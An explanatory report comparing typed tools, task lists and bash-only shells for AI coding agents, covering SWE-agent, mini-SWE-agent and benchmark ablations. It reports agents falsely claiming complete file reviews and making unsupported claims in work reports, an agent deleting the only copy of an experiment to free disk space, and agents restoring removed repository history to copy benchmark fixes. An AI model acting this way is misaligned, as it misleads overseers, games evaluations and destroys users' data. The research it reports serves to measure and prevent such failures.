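# Purpose-built tools, checklists and logs for AI agents, compared with raw shell access

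## What an agent's interface controls and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result each time. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it instructions and tools, runs the actions it chooses and manages the history. The agent-computer interface is the part of the harness that determines which actions the agent can take and what it sees after each one.

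Interfaces differ in how much they let an agent do. A shell is a command line that runs any program or script. The usual one is bash, and an agent with no other general tool is a bash-only agent. A typed tool is a narrower, named action with a fixed list of arguments, which the harness can check before running anything. An agent's tool catalogue is the full set of typed tools it may use. Designers can also add a task list that the agent writes and updates as it works, a completion check that it must pass before declaring the task finished, or a log of what it did. Any of these may change how many tasks the agent finishes, how much the work costs, and how often the agent does damage. A design that improves one of these measures may not improve the others.

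### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single step of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

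The model only proposes a call, and other software, called the harness, executes it, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) point out in *From model to agent*. Every check in an interface happens between the model and the computer. The harness can reject the call, ask a person to decide, or run it and return only part of the output. OpenAI's hosted shell, for example, keeps the beginning and end of a long output and cuts the middle, so an error message there may never reach the model.

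Each step also costs money because the harness resends the history every time. The total text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, although caching lets the provider reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The history must also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An interface that needs three calls where another needs one therefore costs more and fills more of the context window.

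### Changing one line in two ways

A small repair from Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, shows the difference between a shell and a typed tool. The file `primes.py` fails to run because line 19, `for num in range(2, limit + 1)`, lacks the colon Python requires at the end.

An agent with a shell can fix this with `sed`, a standard program that edits text by rule. The command `sed -i '19s/$/:/' primes.py` puts a colon at the end of line 19. It prints nothing and returns an exit code of zero, the usual signal for success. If the agent had earlier inserted a comment at the top of the file, the old line 18, `primes = []`, would now be line 19. The command would put the colon there, again with no output and an exit code of zero. The agent could instead search by pattern, but `sed -i 's/)$/):/' primes.py` adds a colon to every line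 that ends in a closing parenthesis. This file has seven such lines, so the command repairs the intended line but breaks the other six. If a pattern matches nothing, `sed` leaves the file unchanged and also returns zero.

The agent gives the edit tool a file name, the old text and the new text. If the old text occurs exactly once in the file, the harness replaces it and confirms the change. If it occurs more than once, the harness changes nothing and returns an error with a request for more context. If it does not occur, the harness also returns an error. Anthropic suggests that developers run a syntax check after each edit, which would immediately catch a misplaced colon.

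The edit tool can also fail. The old text must match to the last space, so a model that gets the indentation slightly wrong receives an error even when its repair is sound, and needs another step to try again. The count checks only where the edit goes, and the syntax check covers only grammar, so a replacement that dropped the `+ 1` would pass both, and the program would stop its search one number early. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the edit tool rejects files in older text encodings, and its error message tells the agent to use the shell instead. The shell is also far better for bulk work, since one command can make the same change in a hundred files. An agent can chain a syntax check onto its `sed` command too, but the shell doesn't require any check, while the edit tool makes at least the count compulsory.

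### Four kinds of constraint

An interface can limit which actions an agent can take. A shell lets the agent run arbitrary code and take many actions in one step, so it needs controls around it, whereas a tool catalogue exposes only functions that the deployer has authorised. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of office agents on this contrast. An agent that has a tool for reading invoices but none for paying them cannot pay one, whatever text the model produces. This limit holds only while the catalogue is the agent's sole way to act, because an agent that also has a shell may well reach the payment service by another route.

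An agent's interface can also limit which arguments an action accepts. A shell and a typed tool differ only in degree here. Codex's shell tool also defines its arguments (a required command, an optional working directory and an optional time limit), but it accepts any command. A narrower tool takes arguments that the harness can check. In the harness built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guard resolves each file path and rejects any that leads outside the project folder, even through a link.

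Some checks examine the current state before an action runs. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects an edit to a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and it compares a fingerprint of the contents to detect whether something else has changed the file since. A permission layer then allows the action, blocks it or asks first. Anthropic has loosened a similar rule in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read a file before editing it, but newer models may skip this step in some cases. The text being replaced must still match the file exactly, so much of the protection remains.

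Finally, an interface can prompt the agent for a plan or a record. Codex's `update_plan` tool accepts a plan and an optional explanation. Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model for a plan on the first turn and shows it the current version on every later turn. Such tools don't check whether the plan is good or whether the agent follows it. Unless the harness requires a plan or log before the agent can continue, it has an effect only through the information it gives the model, or a person who reads it later.

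### What reliability means

Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on coding agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from public software projects. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests on the fix. Terminal-Bench sets tasks that the agent must complete from start to finish on the command line. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. Studies usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks solved in a run. Solving one more task raises the pass rate by 0.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so small differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0 mean little.

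A pass rate does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and defined consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Take two agents with the same pass rate of 60%. One solves the same six tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other four; its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in three attempts out of five, and its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn to keep the four hopeless tasks away from the first agent, but there is no such way to plan around the second.

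Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across 15 models released over two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results varied even where the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, which is one reason to compare any gain from a new interface against repeated runs of the old one.

Harm needs to be measured separately from average performance, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% still gets an excellent average score. Rahman and colleagues searched 2,518 trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt) and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of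 a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. A simple pattern search over the trajectories missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which suggests that a list of forbidden commands would be a weak safeguard for an interface to rely on. These findings support the advice in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, to measure reliability over the whole trajectory and not just the final result.

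False reports of success are a separate problem, since an agent can admit a failure, or succeed and still misdescribe what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably in their context windows. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

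This kind of shortcut is easy to take in file review, so the figure is probably higher than the rate for ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Both teams could establish the facts only because they had a log of the agent's tool calls that was separate from the agent's own account.

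### How small errors accumulate

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task takes $N$ steps, each step independently succeeds with probability $p$, and any error makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is $p^N$. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 61% of the time at 99.5%. Halving the error rate per step therefore raises the success rate by about 24 percentage points, which is the basic argument for an interface that prevents small slips.

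The formula is too pessimistic when agents can notice and repair their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as a baseline and also presents a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. In the paper's illustrative example, each step carries a 3% chance that a clean run becomes contaminated and a 5% chance that a contaminated run is lost. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With the same error rate but a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive.

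Errors also cluster, although the formula assumes they are independent. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. These rates imply a long-run error rate of about 4.8% per step. If errors were independent at that rate, a quarter of 28-step runs (the average length in that set) would have no mistakes. With clustering, over 40% would have none, but the remaining runs would each contain more mistakes on average.

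Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, though this varied greatly with the kind of work. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors for them. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had much poorer feedback to guide a fix and solved the task only 19% of the time. *ASIWorld* (2026) similarly reports that most agents in a simulated survival world eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details when no error signal prompted them.

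Returning explicit errors is the most promising way an interface could make agents more reliable. When a `sed` pattern matches nothing, the command reports no error, whereas the edit tool returns one that the agent can act on. Two findings suggest that the benefit may be limited. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern of failure under all four harnesses they examined, and attribute the differences to the tasks and their feedback. But those harnesses had run on different sets of tasks, so isolating what a harness contributes would require an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed.

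### Stronger and weaker models

Whether an interface helps may depend on how capable the model is, and researchers have no clean measure of capability. One option is to compare models of different sizes within a family. Fan and colleagues use three versions of Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Size is a fairly clean variable within a family because the models share a maker and much of their design, but it can't be used to rank them against models from other families. *Beyond the Model* (2026) orders the models in two Chinese families by release date, which is a less clean measure. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose fixes usually touch only a few files, the advantage of a richer harness shrank steadily with each newer Qwen model, but among DeepSeek models it was largest in the middle of the range. On two newer benchmarks with more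 complex tasks, the richer harness could help the stronger models more.

A benchmark index, which averages a model's scores on many tests, lets readers compare models from different makers. But each agent score in it comes from a model running in a harness, and the harness can favour one model over another. Fan and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best with the OpenHands harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with SWE-agent. A general index also doesn't track every kind of reliability. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 83% of Claude Sonnet 5's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 75% for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model of the three.

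An average score can also hide how well a model uses a shell, the skill that matters most here. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI trains its models from GPT-5.2 onwards to propose shell commands. A model without such training may do poorly in a shell even if it scores well on general knowledge or mathematics. When a study finds that typed tools help weaker models, those models may mainly lack practice with bash.

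## SWE-agent and its bash-only successor

Researchers at Princeton University released the coding agent SWE-agent in 2024, and the term agent-computer interface comes from their work on it. SWE-agent added special commands for searching, viewing and editing code to an ordinary shell, which considerably raised the pass rate of the models of the time. A year later the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which drops these commands and gives the model only bash. The best current models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified this way. Its developers concluded that capable models no longer need most special commands, but tests of the same models in both harnesses only partly support this.

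*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) starts from an analogy with human programmers, who could do everything in a shell but mostly prefer an editor that marks errors and lets them jump between files. Unlike a person, who can skim past irrelevant text, a language model has to process all of it, which takes compute and can distract the model. The models of 2024 also couldn't interpret images well enough to operate a graphical editor. The Princeton group therefore built a text interface with some of an editor's functions. They watched where agents went wrong on a set of development tasks and changed the commands accordingly.

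### The commands

SWE-agent adds ten commands to a Linux shell, and the agent can still run ordinary shell programs. At each step, the model writes some short reasoning, then one command.

A repair often begins with a search. `find_file` looks for file names, `search_dir` searches every file in a folder for a term, and `search_file` searches a single file. In an example from a Python library for modelling solar power, a search of the whole project for `APPARENT_ZENITH_MODELS` returns only the names of three files and the number of matches in each. Running `search_file` on one of them prints the matching lines with their line numbers. If a search finds more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests making the query more specific. The standard shell search program, `grep`, would print every match into the context window.

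SWE-agent's `open` command displays a file in a window of at most 100 lines. The viewer numbers each line and shows how many lines lie above and below the window. The agent moves the window with `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` or `goto`. An agent in a plain shell can also print part of a file, but to see the next part it has to work out the new range and write the command again.

To change lines 404 to 407, the agent writes `edit 404:407`, the new text and a closing marker. It gets the line numbers from the viewer, which shows the changed passage right after the edit. SWE-agent also runs `flake8`, which checks Python code without executing it, to look for a short list of errors such as bad syntax, wrong indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduced one, SWE-agent reverses the edit and shows the agent the error, the edited code and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving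 out parts of this message. Without the error, the agent might misdiagnose its mistake. It repeated the same faulty edit more often when it couldn't see the edited code, and had to rely on a copy from several steps earlier when the original was left out.

The check sometimes rejects a sensible edit. For example, an agent removing an argument from a function might start with the line that declares it. Later lines still use the name, which is now undefined, so the harness reverses the edit. The agent has to remove the later uses first or change everything in one edit, which is impractical if the function doesn't fit in the viewer.

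SWE-agent also shortens the history, keeping the five most recent results in full and collapsing each older one into a single line. The agent still sees its earlier reasoning and commands, but not old file contents, which may be out of date. When a command such as `sed` prints nothing, the harness returns a message that it ran successfully. Before starting work, the model also receives the complete record of a successful repair as a demonstration.

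### Results against a plain shell

SWE-agent's original scores come from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are far weaker than current models, so the scores are now useful only for comparing one interface with another.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, or 12.47%. The previous best, 3.8%, came from a system that retrieved relevant files and had a model write the fix in one go. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes, SWE-agent solved 54 tasks, or 18.0%. With the same commands, Claude 3 Opus reached 10.46% on the full set and 13.0% on Lite, so the interface also worked for a model it had not been designed around.

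SWE-agent solved 18.0% of Lite, and Yang and colleagues report two gains over a plain shell, each from a different baseline. The score is 64% higher than the 11.0% solved by a shell-only agent that received a demonstration, and 10.7 percentage points higher than the 7.33% solved by one that did not. SWE-agent received a demonstration too, so the 10.7-point gain includes the benefit of the demonstration as well as that of the commands.

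The gain is smaller in fairer comparisons, where both systems get a demonstration or neither does. With a demonstration, SWE-agent's lead over the shell is 7.0 percentage points, or 21 tasks. Without one, SWE-agent solved 16.3% of tasks, a lead of 9.0 points. Either lead is large when the baseline solves about one task in ten. The added cost was small, since a solved task cost $1.67 on average with SWE-agent and $1.46 in the shell with a demonstration.

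### Which parts helped

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time. All these runs used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite.

| Part changed | Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| Editing | No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Editing | No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
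| Viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| History | All results kept in full | 15.0% |

The edit command mattered most. Agents without it had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, and their pass rate was 7.7 points lower, slightly below that of the shell with a demonstration. The syntax check accounts for 3.0 of those points.

Editing remained difficult even with the check. The harness rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of attempts on the full benchmark. Agents trying to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Part of that drop must occur because hard edits are more likely to fail in the first place, but a clear error message did not guarantee recovery. Yang and colleagues had another model classify the failed attempts on Lite, and it attributed 23.4% of them to a series of failed edits.

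One search tool solved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 15.7% for an agent that had no special search commands and used ordinary shell programs. The tool was modeled on editors such as VSCode. It showed one match at a time with the surrounding lines, and the agent moved between matches with `next` and `prev`. A person would look at a few matches and then refine the search, but the agent tended to call `next` until it had seen them all, which could use up its budget or context window. A purpose-built tool can therefore make performance worse if the model doesn't use it the way its designer expected.

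Some of the smaller effects are less certain. A simple binomial calculation suggests that two runs on 300 tasks could typically differ by up to about 3 points by chance alone, which is as large as the apparent benefit of the syntax check or of collapsing old results. Yang and colleagues ran the complete agent six times and its average score varied little, which makes these effects more believable. But the evidence on collapsing old results is mixed. In a preliminary test on 37 other tasks, it helped GPT-4 Turbo by only 1 to 2 points, and in one configuration Claude 3 Opus did better with the full history.

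### What mini-SWE-agent removes

The group, by then based at Princeton and Stanford, released mini-SWE-agent in July 2025. It runs the ordinary agent loop with bash as the only tool. It has no special search, viewer or editor and no automatic syntax check, and it doesn't collapse old results, so the history only grows.

Each command also runs in a new process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next step. The agent has to put the change of folder and the command that depends on it on the same line. Using a new process each time adds little work for the model and makes things much easier for developers. They can move the agent into an isolated environment by changing one function call, and no long-lived shell session can get stuck. The central part of the program is only about 100 lines of Python, although Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts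 the whole program at roughly 9,000.

The developers explain their reasoning on mini-SWE-agent's project page, *Nano SWE Agent*. They write that they put much of their effort into tools and special interfaces in 2024, but that a year later models were capable enough to do without most of them. For new tasks, such as opening a pull request, they suggest telling the model to work out how instead of building a tool for it.

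They had practical reasons too. The original version read commands from the model's plain text, so it worked with any model, including those without support for tool calls. It needs no extra software in the agent's environment. The saved trajectory is exactly the text the model saw, which helps with debugging and with training new models. A model trained in such a plain harness is also less likely to overfit to one harness's peculiarities.

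The developers' stated aim for mini-SWE-agent was to make an agent 100 times simpler than SWE-agent that worked "nearly as well". This is a weaker claim than saying that special commands had become useless. They now recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default and keep SWE-agent for research on different tools or ways of managing the history.

### The bash-only leaderboard

Early SWE-bench leaderboards mixed simple agents with elaborate systems that made several attempts and reviewed them, so a high score could come from a good model or a good harness. The SWE-bench team therefore set up a bash-only leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and later made it the default view for that benchmark. Because every model uses the same harness, readers can use the scores to compare models.

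Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text and, where possible, turned off random sampling. Version 2 uses tool calls and leaves sampling at its default setting. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

At its release, mini-SWE-agent scored 65%. Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led the official leaderboard in February 2026 with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8%. The most recent scores are from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a separate leaderboard that also uses mini-SWE-agent. On September 1, 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the top scores leave little room for improvement. But bash alone is not enough for every model. The open model GPT OSS 120B solved 33.6% of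 the tasks, and Command A solved only 7.8%.

These percentages aren't comparable to SWE-agent's original 12.47%, because SWE-bench Verified leaves out many of the unclear or impossible tasks in the full set. A better baseline is GPT-4o, which is slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo. It solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. The best models now solve four times as many tasks with fewer tools. The improvement in models since 2024 has been far larger than any contribution from special commands.

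Small differences on these leaderboards mean little. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% in the official run and 75.8% in Vals AI's, with the same harness and the same 500 tasks. The two sources also differ on whether Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5.

### The same models in both harnesses

Finding out whether special commands improve on bash alone requires running the same model both ways. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects scores that suggest the commands still helped in 2025, but by less with each new model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. For Claude Sonnet 4 the scores were 72.4% and 64.9%, and for Claude Opus 4 they were 73.2% and 67.6%. The difference shrank from 10.4 points to 7.5 and then 5.6. But the survey combines scores from different sources, whose settings for reasoning and retries may not match,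 and warns against treating them as a controlled experiment.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) provides better evidence. While testing a new coding model, Alibaba's Qwen team itself ran seven models in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Each cell below gives the SWE-agent score, then the mini-SWE-agent score.

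| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 71.8 | 51.6 / 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 61.3 | 50.5 / 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 / 67.2 | 62.3 / 55.5 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 / 70.4 | 63.7 / 61.8 | 45.1 / 39.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 / 70.4 | 66.2 / 62.5 | 40.8 / 39.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 / 70.8 | 63.7 / 62.3 | 47.3 / 42.8 |
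| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 / 71.1 | 62.8 / 56.2 | 42.7 / 38.7 |

SWE-agent did better in 19 of the 21 comparisons. Its average advantage was 3.0 points on Verified, 3.7 on Multilingual and 5.5 on Pro. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the 3-point gap between two evaluators' scores for GPT-5.2, but the same harness is unlikely to come out ahead 19 times out of 21 by chance. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the group, which did about equally well with either harness on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, scored 6 to 8 points lower without SWE-agent.

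By early 2026 the strongest model no longer benefited from SWE-agent, though most others still did. The special commands may not be the reason, because the two harnesses also differ in their instructions and in how they can manage the history. The results also may not apply to the commands of 2024. Zhang's *SWE agent DEEP DIVE* shows that later versions of SWE-agent also come with an editor that replaces one string with another, like the edit tool in Claude Code. Measuring what the tools contribute would require an ablation within a single harness.

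In a few Vals AI results, models scored higher with bash alone than in a commercial product. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But the bash-only runs cost two to three times as much per task and took about four times as long, so the higher scores may be due more to the extra work the models did than to the difference in tools.

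### Why bash became enough

mini-SWE-agent's developers credit general improvements in models. That explanation fits the problems SWE-agent was meant to solve. Yang and colleagues saw agents struggle to count lines, indent correctly and supply the many arguments `sed` requires, and a more careful model makes these mistakes less often. A more capable model can also notice that an edit went wrong and check the file without a prompt from the harness. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are what one would expect if general ability were the main cause.

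General ability can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a small model that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, yet it lost nothing on SWE-bench Verified by switching to bash, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.6 points. One likely reason is that its training included practice with bash. The Qwen team had a larger model attempt coding tasks in six harnesses, including SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, and trained the new model on the successful trajectories. They also found that skill gained in one harness carried over only weakly to others. A model trained on trajectories from OpenHands, a richer harness, did poorly in SWE-agent, although transfer in the other direction was somewhat better.

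OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with Terminus 2, which offers only a command line. GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex, but GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-5.2, which came between these two models, was the first that OpenAI trained to propose shell commands. That timing supports the training explanation. But the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano still scored 12 and 15 points lower outside Codex. If their training was similar to GPT-5.4's, then size matters as well, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to confirm that it was.

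A third explanation is that developers now train their models on tasks very similar to those in SWE-bench. The Qwen team generated about 800,000 software tasks, many of them by planting bugs in real projects and writing matching issue descriptions. A model trained this way may need less help from its interface. The results for Qwen3-Coder-Next also fit this explanation. Its score did not drop on SWE-bench Verified, but it fell 4.0 points on Pro and 6.6 on Multilingual, where the tasks are less like the standard ones.

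Some models have also memorised parts of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the fix with the correct line numbers. An agent that remembers where the bug is has little use for a special search command or file viewer, so memorised answers would make bash look better relative to such tools.

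The highest scores are hard to explain without some exposure of this kind. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and they judged 82 of them (59.4%) to have flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required a function with a specific name that the task never mentioned. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. A very good model might guess some of the missing details from a project's conventions, but Claude Opus 5 probably didn't guess all of them.

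An agent with a shell can also look up the answers, because the tasks come from public projects whose later history may contain the real fix. The Qwen team removed the links to that history before training, but its agents learned to restore them or download the project again. The team then blocked any command that contained both the project's address and a program that could download from it, and manual inspection found no further cheating. SWE-agent also includes a shell, so this problem can inflate scores in both harnesses.

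Memorised or copied answers don't fully explain these results. Claude Opus 4.5 also did about equally well in both harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found memorised answers to be much rarer. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, but the same tasks are broken in both harnesses, so they should not hide a large difference between them. The strongest models therefore do seem able to work well in a shell. Smaller models' success with bash seems to depend more on whether their developers trained them for it, but most developers publish too little about their training to tell how much.

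### A developer's account

By September 2026 some developers had taken the bash-only approach beyond benchmarks. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, describes rebuilding a personal coding harness with only two tools, bash and an image viewer. On the same tasks, it did as well as or better than a version with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. Schmid gives no scores and doesn't name the models or say how many tasks there were, so the evidence is anecdotal.

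The account is more useful for its examples of what agents now do with a shell. In one, the agent has to rename an argument that appears in four files. It writes a short Python program that lists the replacements and how many times each old snippet should occur. If any count is wrong, the program stops without changing anything. Otherwise it edits the files, and the same command then runs a syntax check and the relevant tests. The agent has in effect rebuilt a typed edit tool's uniqueness check and SWE-agent's syntax check, and applied them to four files in one step. In a shell, though, these checks run only if the model writes them.

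In another example, the server logs are too large for the context window, so the agent loads them into a temporary database, calculates which parts of a website fail most often, and prints only the five worst. This serves the same purpose as SWE-agent's summarised search results, but nobody had to design a tool for that question in advance.

Schmid had argued the opposite only months earlier, because a careless shell command could flood the context window, return a confusing error or damage a file through a misplaced quotation mark. Those risks remain in a bare shell, but the new harness guards against several of them in code hidden from the model. It shortens long outputs and tells the agent how to request a smaller part. It reports whether a command failed or timed out, and controls access to files, the network and destructive actions. Much of what the separate tools did has moved into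 the software that runs the shell.

Schmid would still add a tool where it works better than bash. Viewing images requires one, because a shell returns only text and the model has to see a screenshot to judge it. A browser tool is also worthwhile because it can click a button, wait for the page to settle and return a picture in one call, while bash would need at least two steps.

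## Tools and task lists switched on and off for four models

In September 2026 Fan and colleagues published an ablation that comes much closer to isolating the effect of special commands than a comparison of SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent can. They ran four models in a single harness, then removed either the typed tools or the task list and ran the models again. The smallest model did much worse after either change. The largest did slightly better with bash alone, and cost half as much to run on SWE-bench Verified. Without typed tools, a model from another developer solved a third fewer tasks on one benchmark but somewhat more on the other, so the results don't support a general rule that only weak models need tools.

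### One harness, two switches

Three of the models belong to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The fourth, Mistral AI's Mistral-Medium-3.5, has 128 billion. Fan and colleagues tested each model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Version 2.1 repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Some of those tasks had instructions that did not match their tests, and others provided too few resources for even a correct solution to finish.

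With everything switched on, the agent has eight general tools: three for reading, writing and editing files; three for listing folders and searching for files or text; one for fetching web pages; and bash. The bash-only version removes the other seven. An agent with all eight can still do nearly everything through bash. Both versions keep the task list and a tool for retrieving old results, though the agents hardly ever used the retrieval tool in these runs.

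The context window holds 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the history fills 60% of the usable window, the harness replaces bulky older results with short notes, and at 85% it has the model summarise the oldest steps. In separate runs with a window of only 32,000 tokens, the average pass rate on SWE-bench Verified was 35.7 points higher with some method of shortening the history than with none, because without one most attempts overflowed the window and ended. At 128,000 tokens the advantage was 2.7 points. The results on tools and task lists all come from the larger window, where agents seldom run out of space.

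Each version attempted each task once, with at most 300 steps and random sampling turned off. Fan and colleagues calculated costs from the prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. They list no separate price for cached text, so the cost differences could be smaller with a provider that discounts it.

To judge whether a difference in pass rates was more than chance, they used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the tasks on which two versions disagree. Suppose $b$ tasks succeed only with typed tools and $c$ succeed only with bash alone. If the interface made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, when $b$ and $c$ differ, would then be

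$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

They also corrected for making several comparisons at once, so no more than about 5% of the differences they call significant should be false alarms.

### Typed tools or bash alone

In the table below, costs are averages per task and an asterisk marks a significant difference. A positive difference favours typed tools.

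| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate, tools | Pass rate, bash only | Difference (points) | Cost, tools | Cost, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | +15.0* | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | +1.6 | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | −3.6* | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | +23.2* | $3.14 | $1.72 |
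| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | +10.1* | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | +4.5 | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | −5.6 | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | −6.7 | $2.22 | $2.75 |

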